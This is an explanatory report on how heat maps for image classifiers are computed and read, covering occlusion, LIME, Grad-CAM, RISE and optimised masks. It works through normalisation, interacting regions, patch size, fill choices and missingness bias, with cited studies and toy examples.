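# Occlusion maps, LIME and Grad-CAM: what heat maps of image classifiers show and what they leave out

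## Image classifiers and the heat maps drawn for them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives a number to each label on a fixed list, such as "greyhound", "soup bowl" or "pneumonia". The label with the highest number is its answer. Most modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of weights set by training on example pictures, and nobody can tell by reading the weights why a particular picture got a particular label. A heat map, often called a saliency map, is a common attempt to explain this. It is an overlay that gives each place in the picture a number for its importance to the classifier's output. Occlusion, LIME and Grad-CAM are three well-known ways to compute that number. Occlusion covers part of the picture and runs the classifier again, LIME fits a simple model to the results of many such coverings, and Grad-CAM uses signals inside the network without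 covering any of the picture.

### From pixels to class scores

The classic image classifier is a convolutional network. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) gives the dimensions of one at nearly every stage. The picture enters as 224 by 224 pixels in three colour planes, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer has 96 filters, each a small grid of weights covering 7 by 7 pixels. The network slides each filter across the picture two pixels at a time. At each stop, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as a dark-to-light edge, and small or negative elsewhere. A rectifier (ReLU) then sets every negative sum to zero.

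The sums for one filter, laid out in the order of the stops, form a grid called a feature map, which records where the pattern appeared and how strongly. Each number in the grid is an activation. Pooling then shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest activation in each 3 by 3 block, which preserves only the pattern's rough position. By the end of the first layer, the picture has become 96 feature maps, each 55 by 55 cells.

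Four more layers of filters follow, each working on the maps from the layer before, and the patterns they detect grow more complex from layer to layer. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth. A person would not always pick the same patterns. One fifth-layer map responded to pictures that seemed to have little in common until the visualisation showed grass in the background of all of them. After the fifth layer, the network has 256 feature maps of only 6 by 6 cells each. Neighbouring cells correspond to points 32 pixels apart in the original picture, and each cell draws on a patch wider than that.

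The classifier head is the last part of the network, which turns feature maps into class scores. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the head puts all 9,216 activations (6 × 6 × 256) into one list and passes them through fully connected layers, where each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs and the values are no longer arranged in a grid. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) used a simpler head. It averages each feature map to a single number, multiplies that number by a weight for the class, and adds up the results. With either head, training supplies one label per picture and no information about where the object is, so any location information in the feature maps is a by-product of training.

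What leaves the head is a class score, or logit, for every class. It can be any number, positive or negative. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores $s$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a network has three classes and gives "husky" a score of 5, "malamute" 3 and "tennis ball" 1. The probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 1.6%. If a change to the picture lowers only the malamute score, from 3 to 1, the husky probability rises to 96% even though the husky score stays the same.

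A heat map can track a class's score or its probability, and the two can behave differently. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated artificial pictures that maximised a class's score. They chose the score because a picture can also raise a class's probability by lowering the other scores. The three methods in this report do not all use the same number. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability of the correct class. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) fitted their simple model to the probability too. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) used the score before the softmax.

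Newer classifiers are often vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how they cut the picture into fixed square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and use a mechanism called attention to mix information between all the patches at every layer. A patch's numbers can therefore carry information from anywhere in the picture, whereas a cell in a convolutional feature map stays tied to its part of the picture because each filter works only on a neighbourhood.

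### What a gradient measures

A gradient measures how much a score changes relative to a small change in a value that feeds into it. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the husky score by 0.002, the gradient of the husky score with respect to that pixel is 0.2. A negative gradient means that brightening the pixel lowers the score. The same definition applies later in the network, where the gradient with respect to an activation in a feature map measures how the score changes when that one cell becomes slightly more active.

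Backpropagation, which training uses to adjust the weights, works backwards from the score and computes all 150,528 pixel gradients in a single pass, without changing each pixel separately. Making a heat map leaves the weights unchanged.

Simonyan and colleagues justified using gradients to measure importance by starting from a linear classifier, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels of the picture $I$ plus a constant. The size of each weight measures how much its pixel affects the score. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given picture $I_0$, and the weights of that function are the gradients of the score at $I_0$. Their heat map showed the largest absolute gradient among the three colour values at each pixel.

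The approximation holds only for small changes. For example, a unit inside a network might output the sum of its two inputs, up to a maximum of 1. If both inputs are 0.8, the unit is saturated, and a small change to either input doesn't change the output, so both gradients are zero. Yet setting one input to zero lowers the output to 0.8. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, uses a similar case to show how a gradient map can mark an input as unimportant even though the output depends on it.

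### How a heat map reaches the screen

The numbers behind a heat map usually form a much smaller grid than the picture. In *CAPE*, Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues (2024) used maps of 7 by 7 cells for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 49 numbers for 50,176 pixels. The usual method, described in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), is to normalise the values to a fixed range, enlarge the grid to the size of the picture, and lay it over the picture. Chowdhury and colleagues enlarge the grid before normalising, which makes little visible difference. Software then assigns colours to the values.

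Several features of the finished image therefore come from the drawing, not from the classifier. Grad-CAM maps have soft, rounded blobs because interpolation blends each coarse cell into its neighbours. The crisp outlines in a LIME picture come from a separate program that divides the photograph into superpixels, patches of adjoining, similar pixels. Colours also have no fixed meaning. In the opening figure of the Grad-CAM paper, strong evidence for the class is red in the Grad-CAM panels and blue in the occlusion panels beside them.

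Normalisation does the most to mislead. *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019) writes out the common min-max rule, which takes each value $h$ in the map to

$$h' = \frac{h - h_{\min}}{h_{\max} - h_{\min}}$$

Rescaling always sets the strongest place in the map to 1 and the weakest to 0. Two maps with the same pattern therefore look identical after rescaling, even if the raw values run from 0 to 8 in one and from 0 to 0.08 in the other. Rescaling can also exaggerate small differences. If every cell has a raw value between 7 and 8, the cells at 7 get the coldest colour, and a nearly even spread of evidence looks like a sharp hot spot.

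Zhou and colleagues showed that, with the simple averaging head, the cells of the raw map for a class add up to the class score (they left out a small constant term). The raw map therefore holds the strength of the evidence, and scaling removes it. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that scaled maps rank the regions within one picture for one class, but cannot show how much a region contributed to the prediction or support a comparison between classes. In their example, a husky map and a malamute map had similar values, and subtracting one from the other gave nothing useful. They note that scaling all the classes by one shared maximum would make the maps comparable with each other, but the values would still be relative.

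*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) tried to explain in plain English what one normalised value in a heat map means. Its best explanation was that the value is an internal feature value measured relative to the largest one in the same picture, which the paper called "hardly communicable even to experts".

A smaller problem is that a single extreme cell pushes all the others towards the cold end of the scale, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. The same textbook says that some fixed range is still necessary for comparing maps of many pictures consistently. Another problem is that raw Grad-CAM values can lie so near zero that the division becomes unreliable. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) reports this and adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the result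 stable. Tiny raw values are not a sure sign of weak evidence, because gradients also shrink where units have saturated. Printing the raw minimum and maximum next to the colour bar would at least let a reader tell the two maps in the example above apart.

### Three methods and the access they need

In November 2013, Zeiler and Fergus published the occlusion method, which slides a grey square over the picture and records the output at each position. A month later, Simonyan and colleagues published a method that uses gradients at the pixels. In December 2015, Zhou and colleagues introduced class activation mapping, which computes a heat map directly from the feature maps but works only for networks with an averaging head. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) appeared in February 2016. Later that year, Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) extended Zhou and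 colleagues' idea to convolutional networks with other heads, without retraining them.

Research since then has mostly refined existing methods. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) collected 57 papers, from selected publishers, that propose or analyse maps of the class activation family, excluding the many papers that only show a Grad-CAM picture. They still treat gradient-based methods as the field's reference point and write that a heat map "is not a complete explanation of a neural network".

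The methods require different access to the classifier. Occlusion and LIME need only its outputs. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) lists occlusion among the methods that modify the input and treat the network as a black box. LIME does not require a neural network, and Ribeiro and colleagues also ran it on random forests, which combine many decision trees. Grad-CAM needs the activations of a chosen layer and the gradients that flow back to it. A hospital that sends scans to a vendor's server and gets back a list of probabilities can therefore use occlusion or LIME on the product, but it cannot use Grad-CAM unless the vendor provides access to those activations and gradients.

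Occlusion and LIME need less access to the classifier than Grad-CAM does, but more computation. Occlusion runs the classifier once for each position of the square, so a 14 by 14 grid takes 196 runs, plus one for the untouched picture. LIME takes one run per altered copy, and the user chooses the number of copies. Ribeiro and colleagues reported about ten minutes per picture for Inception, a large image network from Google, on 2016 hardware. Grad-CAM takes one forward run and part of a backward one, which is typically an order of magnitude less work than classifying many altered pictures, according to Selvaraju and colleagues. Faster hardware has made the absolute times matter less, but the ratio still matters to anyone who wants maps for a hundred thousand scans.

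### Three questions to bring to a map

*Saliency Maps* includes a photograph of a dog with a book. VGG-16, a standard network, labels the photograph "greyhound" with a probability of 35%, and the Grad-CAM map for that label highlights the book but not the dog. Whether anything has gone wrong, and what, depends on what the viewer wanted to know.

A viewer may want a heat map to show where the object is. If the image shows a dog, a person can outline the dog and check whether the hot area falls inside the outline. This check uses no information about how the network works.

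Another viewer may want to know which places the model relied on, and the outline doesn't show this. The network may have relied on the book, perhaps because of some accident in its training pictures, in which case the map has revealed something worth knowing. Or it may have used the dog, in which case the map is wrong. The same chapter shows a bowl of ramen, correctly labelled "soup bowl". One method highlights the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while Grad-CAM highlights the eggs and the upper part of the bowl. Both sets of places are plausible, and studying the photograph more closely won't show which the model used.

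The remaining question is why the model gave this answer. Answering it means finding out what the network detected in the parts of the image it used (a shape, a texture, a colour or some combination) and how that led it to favour one label over the others. A developer would probably ask this first about the chapter's third photograph, an octopus on the sea floor that the network labels "eel" with a probability of 70%.

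## Occlusion: comparing the score with and without a region

Occlusion tests whether a classifier relied on part of a picture by replacing that part with something else and running the classifier again. Let $x$ be the picture, $R$ a region of it, and $f$ the output that the heat map tracks, which may be a class score or a probability. The importance of the region is

$$\phi_R = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R})$$

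where $x_{\setminus R}$ is the same picture with a fill value, such as flat grey, in place of $R$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that divide an output among the inputs, defines occlusion in the same way.

If a classifier gives a photograph of a husky a probability of 0.90 for the husky class, and only 0.30 once grey covers the muzzle, the importance of the muzzle is 0.60. An importance of zero means the output stayed the same. A negative importance means the output rose, so the region had been lowering it. For example, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, blurred a box around the back bumper of a truck, and the probability of the truck class rose from 0.717 to 0.850, so the importance of the bumper was −0.133.

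Occlusion measures a region's importance by comparing the classifier's score on the original image with its score when a fill replaces the region. What counts as removing the region depends on the fill, so the same region can get different importances with different fills.

### Sliding a patch across the picture

The usual way to turn the formula into a heat map has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the untouched picture and store $f(x)$.
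2. Cover a square patch of $p$ by $p$ pixels in the top-left corner, run the classifier again, and store the drop in the output.
3. Move the patch by $s$ pixels, a distance called the stride, and repeat until the patch has crossed the whole picture.
4. Give each pixel the average of the drops from all the patches that covered it.

A patch $p$ pixels wide that moves $s$ pixels at a time across a square picture $D$ pixels wide has $(D-p)/s + 1$ positions in each direction, with the fraction rounded down. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used a 29-pixel patch and a stride of 3 on pictures 224 pixels wide, which gives 66 positions in each direction and 4,356 covered pictures. For a comparison in *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a 64-pixel patch and a stride of 8, which lowers the number to 441. Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman (2020),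 in *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*, counted 401,408 runs for a search that tries eight patch sizes at every pixel.

Implementations differ in how they turn the drops in score into a map. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* assigns each drop to the centre of its patch and then enlarges the 66 by 66 grid to the size of the picture. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, divide each drop by the number of pixels in the patch and then average the results where patches overlap. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) moves a 5-pixel patch one pixel at a time and averages the drops without dividing them first.

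A tiny case shows what averaging does. Take a picture of 3 by 3 cells, a patch of 2 by 2 cells and a stride of one cell, so that the patch has four positions. Suppose the classifier uses nothing but the top-left cell, and its probability is 0.90 with that cell visible and 0.10 with it covered. Only one of the four positions covers the cell, so the drops are 0.80, 0, 0 and 0. The averages are:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
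|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hottest cell is the correct one, but three neighbours that the classifier ignores also have positive values because they shared a patch with it. If the classifier used only the central cell, the map would not identify it, because the patch covers the centre in all four positions. Every drop would be 0.80, and all nine cells would get the same value.

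### Experiments with covered pictures

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to find out whether their network recognised the object itself or relied on its surroundings. For each position of the grey square, they recorded the probability of the correct class and the most probable label. They also recorded the total activation in the fifth-layer feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered picture. Their figure shows results for three pictures and plots the probability that remained, not the drop, so low values mark the important places. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) also notes that the colour at each place gives the result with that place covered.

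The first picture shows a Pomeranian and a ball. The strongest feature map responded to the dog's face, and covering it with the square sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian". When the square hid the face but not the ball, the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball".

In the picture of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the bodywork, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. These regions can differ because the classifier head combines 256 feature maps, and a strong activation adds little to the score if its weight for the class is small. Someone looking only at the strongest feature map would have concluded that the network identified the car by its lettering.

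The third picture contains an Afghan hound and several other objects. The strongest feature map responded to faces, while the probability of the correct class depended on the dog. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* notes that the network confused the hound with an ice lolly when parts of the picture were covered, and suggests that this needs further investigation.

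Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was clearly locating the objects. They changed each picture and measured the effect, so the evidence for these pictures is direct. But three pictures are too few to show how often the network relies on background instead.

They also used occlusion to measure changes inside the network. They covered the same part of the face, such as the left eye, in five pictures of dogs and compared how the fifth-layer features changed. The changes were more alike for eyes and noses (0.067 to 0.079, where lower means more alike) than for random patches (0.107), which suggests that the layer represented those parts similarly across dogs. Two layers later, the difference between face parts and random patches had almost disappeared.

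The covered area can be any shape, not just a square. Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding*, studied two networks that detect gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or a ring. They set a ring of pixels, five pixels wide, to zero and varied its radius. Accuracy on simulated lenses fell furthest, to about 75%, when the ring hid the zone between 1.3 and 2.1 arcseconds from the centre, where the arcs of a typical lens in their survey appear. Because they knew where the evidence ought to be, they could choose a shape that tested for it and average the result over thousands of pictures.

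### Regions that duplicate or depend on each other

Removing one region at a time gives misleading numbers when regions interact. For example, a classifier's score might always be either 10 or 0, depending on two regions, A and B. The classifier could give a score of 10 when either region is present, or only when both are.

| Visible regions | Score if either suffices | Score if both are needed |
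|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 10 |
| A only | 10 | 0 |
| B only | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If either A or B alone is enough for a score of 10, covering one leaves the score at 10 because the other is still visible. Both regions get an importance of zero and the map is blank, although the whole score comes from them. A photograph of two huskies could produce this result, since hiding one dog leaves the other in view.

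If the classifier needs both regions, covering A alone lowers the score by all 10 points, and so does covering B alone. The importances then add up to 20, twice the possible drop. A classifier that recognises a bicycle only when it detects two wheels would behave like this. The importances add up to 10 when the regions contribute independently, for example when A always adds 6 points and B always adds 4.

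When two inputs are partly redundant, occlusion captures only part of their combined importance. In the earlier example of a saturated unit, with two inputs of 0.8 and a cap of 1, removing either input alone lowers the output by 0.2. These separate importances add up to 0.4, but removing both inputs lowers the output by 1.

Occlusion uses the first three rows of the table but not the last, where both regions are hidden. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains this omission using the Shapley value, a concept from game theory that averages a region's contribution over all combinations of the other regions. Occlusion measures the contribution only when all the other regions are visible. Running every combination is impossible for a real picture, because a grid of 196 cells has $2^{196}$ combinations, or about $10^{59}$.

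A cold area on an occlusion map may therefore be one that the classifier did not use or one that another part of the picture duplicated. A map can also be cold because the answer depends on something being absent. When Jacobs and colleagues covered rings in pictures of ordinary galaxies, the networks' confidence that the pictures showed no lens stayed the same. This is probably because "no lens" depends on a lack of arcs, and a picture without arcs still has none after part of it is covered.

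### Saturation

Converting scores to probabilities can also make importances too small. In a two-class network with a single score $s$, the probability is the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which flattens out near 1. Suppose covering a region lowers the score by a third, from 9 to 6. The probability falls only from 0.9999 to 0.9975. The same three-point drop from 3 to 0 would cut the probability from 0.95 to 0.50. Measured in probability, the region would be about 190 times as important in the second case, where the network starts out less confident.

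This matters most on clear photographs, where classifiers are often very confident. The map then consists of drops of a few thousandths, and rescaling stretches them over the full range of colours. Tracking the class score avoids the flattening but ignores changes in the scores of rival classes. It also does not help with the two huskies, because the class score itself stays the same there.

### Patch size

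The patch size determines how much duplicated evidence a single step can remove. A small patch on a large dog might hide one ear but leave the other ear, the muzzle and the coat in view, and any of these may be enough to produce the label. *SAM* (2020), a study of how heat maps depend on their settings, found that occlusion maps tend to be blank when the patch is much smaller than the object. Jacobs and colleagues covered areas larger than one pixel because they considered the effect of a single pixel on the classification negligible.

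A patch much larger than the object has the opposite effect and exaggerates the hot area. *SAM* placed a tennis ball 19 pixels wide on an empty background, and the hot area grew with the patch because a wider patch touches the ball from more positions. A patch of width $p$ touches it from $19 + p - 1$ positions across the picture, which is 23 positions for a 5-pixel patch, 47 for a 29-pixel patch and 71 for a 53-pixel patch. If the map records each drop at the centre of the patch, the hot area can be that wide, although a patch that only covers the edge of the ball may not lower the score.

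*SAM* also compared maps of the same photograph made with patches of 5, 17, 41 and 53 pixels against a map made with a 29-pixel patch. Changing the patch size altered the occlusion maps more than changing the settings of the other methods tested altered theirs. There is no standard patch size. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* notes that users often choose the size, stride and colour of the patch by rule of thumb, and that other choices can change the map radically.

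Mokuwe and colleagues instead let a program choose each patch's position and size, from 50 to 150 pixels, using earlier results on the same picture, and stopped after 200 runs. On 500 pictures, their maps placed a larger share of their total importance inside the box around the object than maps from exhaustive sliding did. Their maps were therefore better at finding the object, but not necessarily at showing what the network had used, which might have been outside the box. With a plain sliding patch, it is probably safest to make maps at several patch sizes and distrust any hot spot that appears at only one.

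### Necessity and sufficiency

A region is necessary if removing it changes the classifier's answer, and sufficient if the region alone preserves that answer. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) defines the test for necessity as masking only the region, and the test for sufficiency as masking everything else.

A sliding patch tests only whether a region is necessary, which explains its results on the two rules. When either region is sufficient for the score, neither is necessary, so the map is blank. When the classifier needs both, covering either one removes the full score, even though neither is sufficient alone.

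*SUNY* (2023) turns the distinction into two numbers for a highlighted region:

$$N = \frac{p(x) - p(\text{region removed})}{p(x) \times \text{size}} \qquad S = \frac{p(\text{region only})}{p(x) \times \text{size}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the class. Dividing by the size of the region favours small regions. Suppose a region covers 10% of a picture, and the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.90 for the whole picture. If the probability is 0.60 with the region removed and 0.72 with only the region visible, then $N$ is about 3.3 and $S$ is 8. The region alone keeps 80% of the original probability, but the rest of the picture alone still keeps about 67%.

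The strictness of the sufficiency test depends on what "preserving the answer" means. If only the top label has to stay the same, a region could pass even if that label's probability fell from 95% to 30%. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* therefore adds a version of the test that takes confidence into account.

A more basic limit is that these tests cover only one picture. A husky's ear is sufficient in the strong sense if every picture containing that ear gets the label "husky". Researchers usually test a weaker property, which *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) calls deletion sufficiency. It means that the label stays the same whatever else is deleted from this one picture. Many studies check only the case where everything else is deleted at once. The paper proves that deletion sufficiency is strictly weaker than sufficiency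 and gives no guarantee for any other picture. For example, the classifier might label the ear "husky" on a grey background but not on a photograph of a cat.

### Random masks

Petsiuk and colleagues dealt with interacting regions by hiding many parts of the picture at once, in random combinations. Their method, RISE, starts with a grid of 7 by 7 cells and keeps or hides each cell with equal probability. It enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the picture, shifts it by a random number of pixels, and multiplies the picture by the result, which darkens the hidden parts. The classifier then runs on the masked picture. After thousands of masks, the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is the average output over the masks $M$ that kept it:

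$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\right]$$

The masks are coarse and smooth because hiding pixels independently can change the output erratically and would create too many combinations to sample well.

Under the either-suffices rule, RISE gives A and B a value of 10 each, since the score is always 10 when one of them is visible. A region that the classifier ignores gets 7.5, the average over all four rows of the table, so the map of the two huskies is no longer blank. When the classifier needs both regions, A and B get 5 and an ignored region gets 2.5. The difference between relevant and ignored regions is 2.5 under both rules, so the two maps look identical after rescaling. RISE therefore finds the regions that matter but cannot show whether one is enough or both are needed. Because ignored regions also have values well above zero, only differences within the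 map are informative.

In one example from the paper, a network given a photograph of sheep also assigned some probability to "cow". The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training pictures contained few black sheep.

RISE needs only the classifier's outputs, but it has to run the classifier many times. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 runs per picture for one network and 8,000 for another, compared with 441 for their sliding patch. Even 8,000 masks are a tiny sample of the $2^{49}$ possible grids, and they attribute the speckled backgrounds in some of their maps partly to this limited sample. RISE scored better than the sliding patch when they deleted or restored pixels in the order of importance given by the map and tracked the class probability.

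### Optimised masks

Instead of averaging over random combinations, a program can search for the most informative one. Fong and Vedaldi described two such searches. The deletion game looks for the smallest area whose removal makes the class score collapse, and the preservation game looks for the smallest area that keeps the score high on its own. For deletion, the mask $m$ has a value between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept) at every pixel, and the program minimises

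$$\lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x; m))$$

The first term measures how much of the picture the mask removes, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty per pixel. The second is the class output for the masked picture. The program starts with a central disc just large enough to suppress 99% of the output, then improves the mask over 300 rounds using the network's gradients, which a sliding patch and RISE don't need.

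Both games handle one of the toy rules well and leave something out on the other:

| Method | Either region suffices | Both regions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | Marks neither | Marks both, each with the full score |
| RISE | Marks both | Marks both |
| Deletion game | Marks both | Marks only one |
| Preservation game | Marks only one | Marks both |

The deletion game has to remove both huskies but only one bicycle wheel, so the other wheel stays unmarked even though the classification depends on it too. The preservation game keeps both wheels but only one husky. When the mask includes only one of two equal regions, the choice between them is arbitrary.

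Searching also creates a problem, because a program that can draw any mask may find one that lowers the score without removing the object. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it left a pole in place and added sharp artefacts to the sky. They reduced such effects by building the mask from a coarse grid, penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and shifting the mask slightly at random so that its effect couldn't depend on exact positions.

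Anyone can check the result by covering the marked area and running the classifier again. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask marked a spoon and not the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi covered each by hand and found that hiding the spoon lowered the probability of that label more. They suspected that the training pictures for this class contained more spoons than jars, and the ones they looked at seemed to confirm it.

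*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAMS, a current version of the preservation game. The program stores the network's output for the original picture and adjusts a soft mask so that the masked picture produces nearly the same output. A penalty on the visible area keeps the mask small. The program fills the area outside the mask with a mixture of two altered copies of the picture, one heavily distorted and one heavily blurred. The output can be a class probability or an internal representation, and the choice changes which pixels the mask keeps.

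To test the masks, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels and replaced the rest with a fill designed to avoid the artefacts of flat colour. The probability of the class then averaged 74.2% on one vision transformer and 76.3% on another, compared with 56.4% and 58.9% for the best competing method. Part of this lead is to be expected, because SEAMS optimises what the test measures and most of its competitors do not. The search took about 49 seconds per picture at the full benchmark setting. With a tenth of the steps, it took about 5 seconds and still beat every competitor on this test.

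The same paper compared the masks for a vision transformer and a convolutional network. For class probabilities, the overlap between the two networks' masks (shared area divided by total area covered) was 0.13. Repeated searches on the same network overlapped by about 0.6, so chance in the search cannot explain most of the difference. The two networks seem to need different pixels for the same label. Even the repeated searches fell well short of full overlap, possibly because several small sets of pixels can each preserve the answer. If so, a mask shows only one of those sets.

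Trędowicz and colleagues warn against reading their masks as ordinary maps of importance. The marked pixels preserve the classifier's output together with the distorted and blurred material around them, but might not preserve it on a plain grey background.

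## What replaces a removed region

A picture has a value at every pixel, so nobody can delete pixels from it the way an editor deletes a word from a sentence. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that a convolutional network slides its filters over an unbroken grid, so it cannot skip a region. People instead overwrite the region with pixels they hope are meaningless. Every occlusion therefore compares the picture with one particular altered picture.

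A linear classifier shows how much the choice of fill can matter. For such a classifier, the importance of a region $R$ is

$$\phi_R = \sum_{i \in R} w_i \, (x_i - r_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of pixel $i$, $x_i$ its original value and $r_i$ its fill value. Take one pixel in the fur of a black cat, with a brightness of 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose its weight for the class "black cat" is −2, so that darkness raises the score. With a white fill, the pixel's importance is 1.8. With mid-grey it is 0.8, and with black it is −0.2. The classifier treats dark fur as evidence for the cat in all three cases, but the black fill makes the fur look like weak evidence against it.

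### The usual fills

Each fill turns occlusion into a slightly different comparison.

| Fill | What the comparison measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black | The change if the region were black | Dark regions hardly change |
| Mid-grey | The change if a flat grey panel hid the region | The panel has a shape of its own |
| Dataset mean | The change if the region had the average colour of the training pictures | Same as for grey |
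| Noise | The change if static hid the region | Real pictures rarely contain static |
| Blur | The change if the region lost its fine detail | Colours and coarse shapes remain |
| Inpainting | The change if the region held what such surroundings usually contain | The evidence may come back |

Black is a popular fill partly because of a rule of thumb that inputs near zero are neutral. Jain and colleagues consider this choice arbitrary when the fill covers only part of the picture or when the network adds constants to its sums, as most do. Zero is also not always black, because software often subtracts the average colour of the training pictures first, which makes an input of zero a brownish grey.

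Black fails most clearly as a replacement when the region is already black, because covering it leaves the picture unchanged and gives the region an importance of exactly zero. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out patches of brain scans and noted that some were already black. Air-filled lung is dark on a chest X-ray, so a classifier that used clear lungs as a sign of health could appear to ignore them.

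Grey avoids this problem for dark objects but not for grey ones. Mokuwe and colleagues set all three colour values to 128, the middle of the range. A square of that colour has straight edges and corners, which a network's early filters detect like any others. Several squares can also form a pattern. When Jain and colleagues blacked out random patches in a photograph of a flatworm, the mask looked like a crossword grid, and a convolutional network labelled the image "crossword puzzle".

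Filling the region with noise leaves no outline inside it, but networks can classify noise with high confidence. Qiu, Yang and colleagues cite a handwritten-digit classifier that was 91% confident in its prediction for an image of pure noise (*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, 2021).

Blurring a region removes less of it. When Jain and colleagues blurred whole photographs, they could still roughly tell what many of them showed. A region can therefore get a low importance score because the blur left enough of it for the classifier to use.

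Inpainting uses a separate generative model to fill the gap with plausible content. If the gap hides one eye of a dog, the plausible content is an eye. The classifier's output then stays about the same, so the eye gets an importance near zero because the surroundings made it predictable, even if the classifier relied on it heavily.

### The off-distribution objection

A more general objection applies to almost every fill. It runs as follows:

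1. Occlusion runs the classifier on a picture with a foreign patch in it.
2. The training pictures had no such patches, so the altered picture lies outside the range, or distribution, of pictures the classifier learned from.
3. Outside that range, the output can change because of the patch itself.
4. A fall in the score may therefore reflect the hole and not the loss of the region.

The first premise is true of any convolutional network. Whether the second is true depends on the case, since photographs contain grey walls, scans have black borders, and some developers blank out random patches during training. One small grey square is also less unusual than a picture missing half its area. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and only an experiment can show how often it holds.

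Even if all three are true, the pattern in the map may not change. Suppose a grey square lowers the output by 0.20 wherever it is placed, and hiding a husky's muzzle lowers it by a further 0.40. The drops are 0.60 at the muzzle and 0.20 elsewhere. Min-max rescaling turns these into 1 and 0, as it would if the square had no effect of its own. The fill distorts the pattern only if its own effect is larger in some places than in others, perhaps because a grey square stands out against fur but not against a pavement.

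The number accurately records what the classifier does when someone pastes a grey square over the muzzle, but it does not follow that the classifier relied on the muzzle to the same degree in the original picture. Li and colleagues raise the same problem for tests that score heat maps by deleting pixels, because removing even unimportant pixels may change the output enormously.

### Missingness bias

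Jain and colleagues tested the third premise on 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They cut each picture into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them. They compared ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 but could drop them completely for ViT-S.

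When half of each picture was blacked out at random, ResNet-50's answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". This distortion is called missingness bias. A transformer's answers stayed spread over the classes.

A classifier's prediction could also change because the removed patches contained evidence for the original label, so the order of removal matters. Jain and colleagues ranked patches by salience using a gradient-based map, then removed them from most to least salient, in the reverse order, or at random. ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was missing, most of the new predictions had little to do with the original label. A gradient map is only a rough guide to what the network uses, but the loss of background seems unlikely to explain why a flatworm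 was classified as a crossword.

Filling the removed regions with the dataset mean, a random colour for each picture or a random colour for each pixel gave results close to those for black. Blur reduced the bias but did not remove it. The bias was also weaker with very large patches, possibly because they leave fewer edges for the same missing area.

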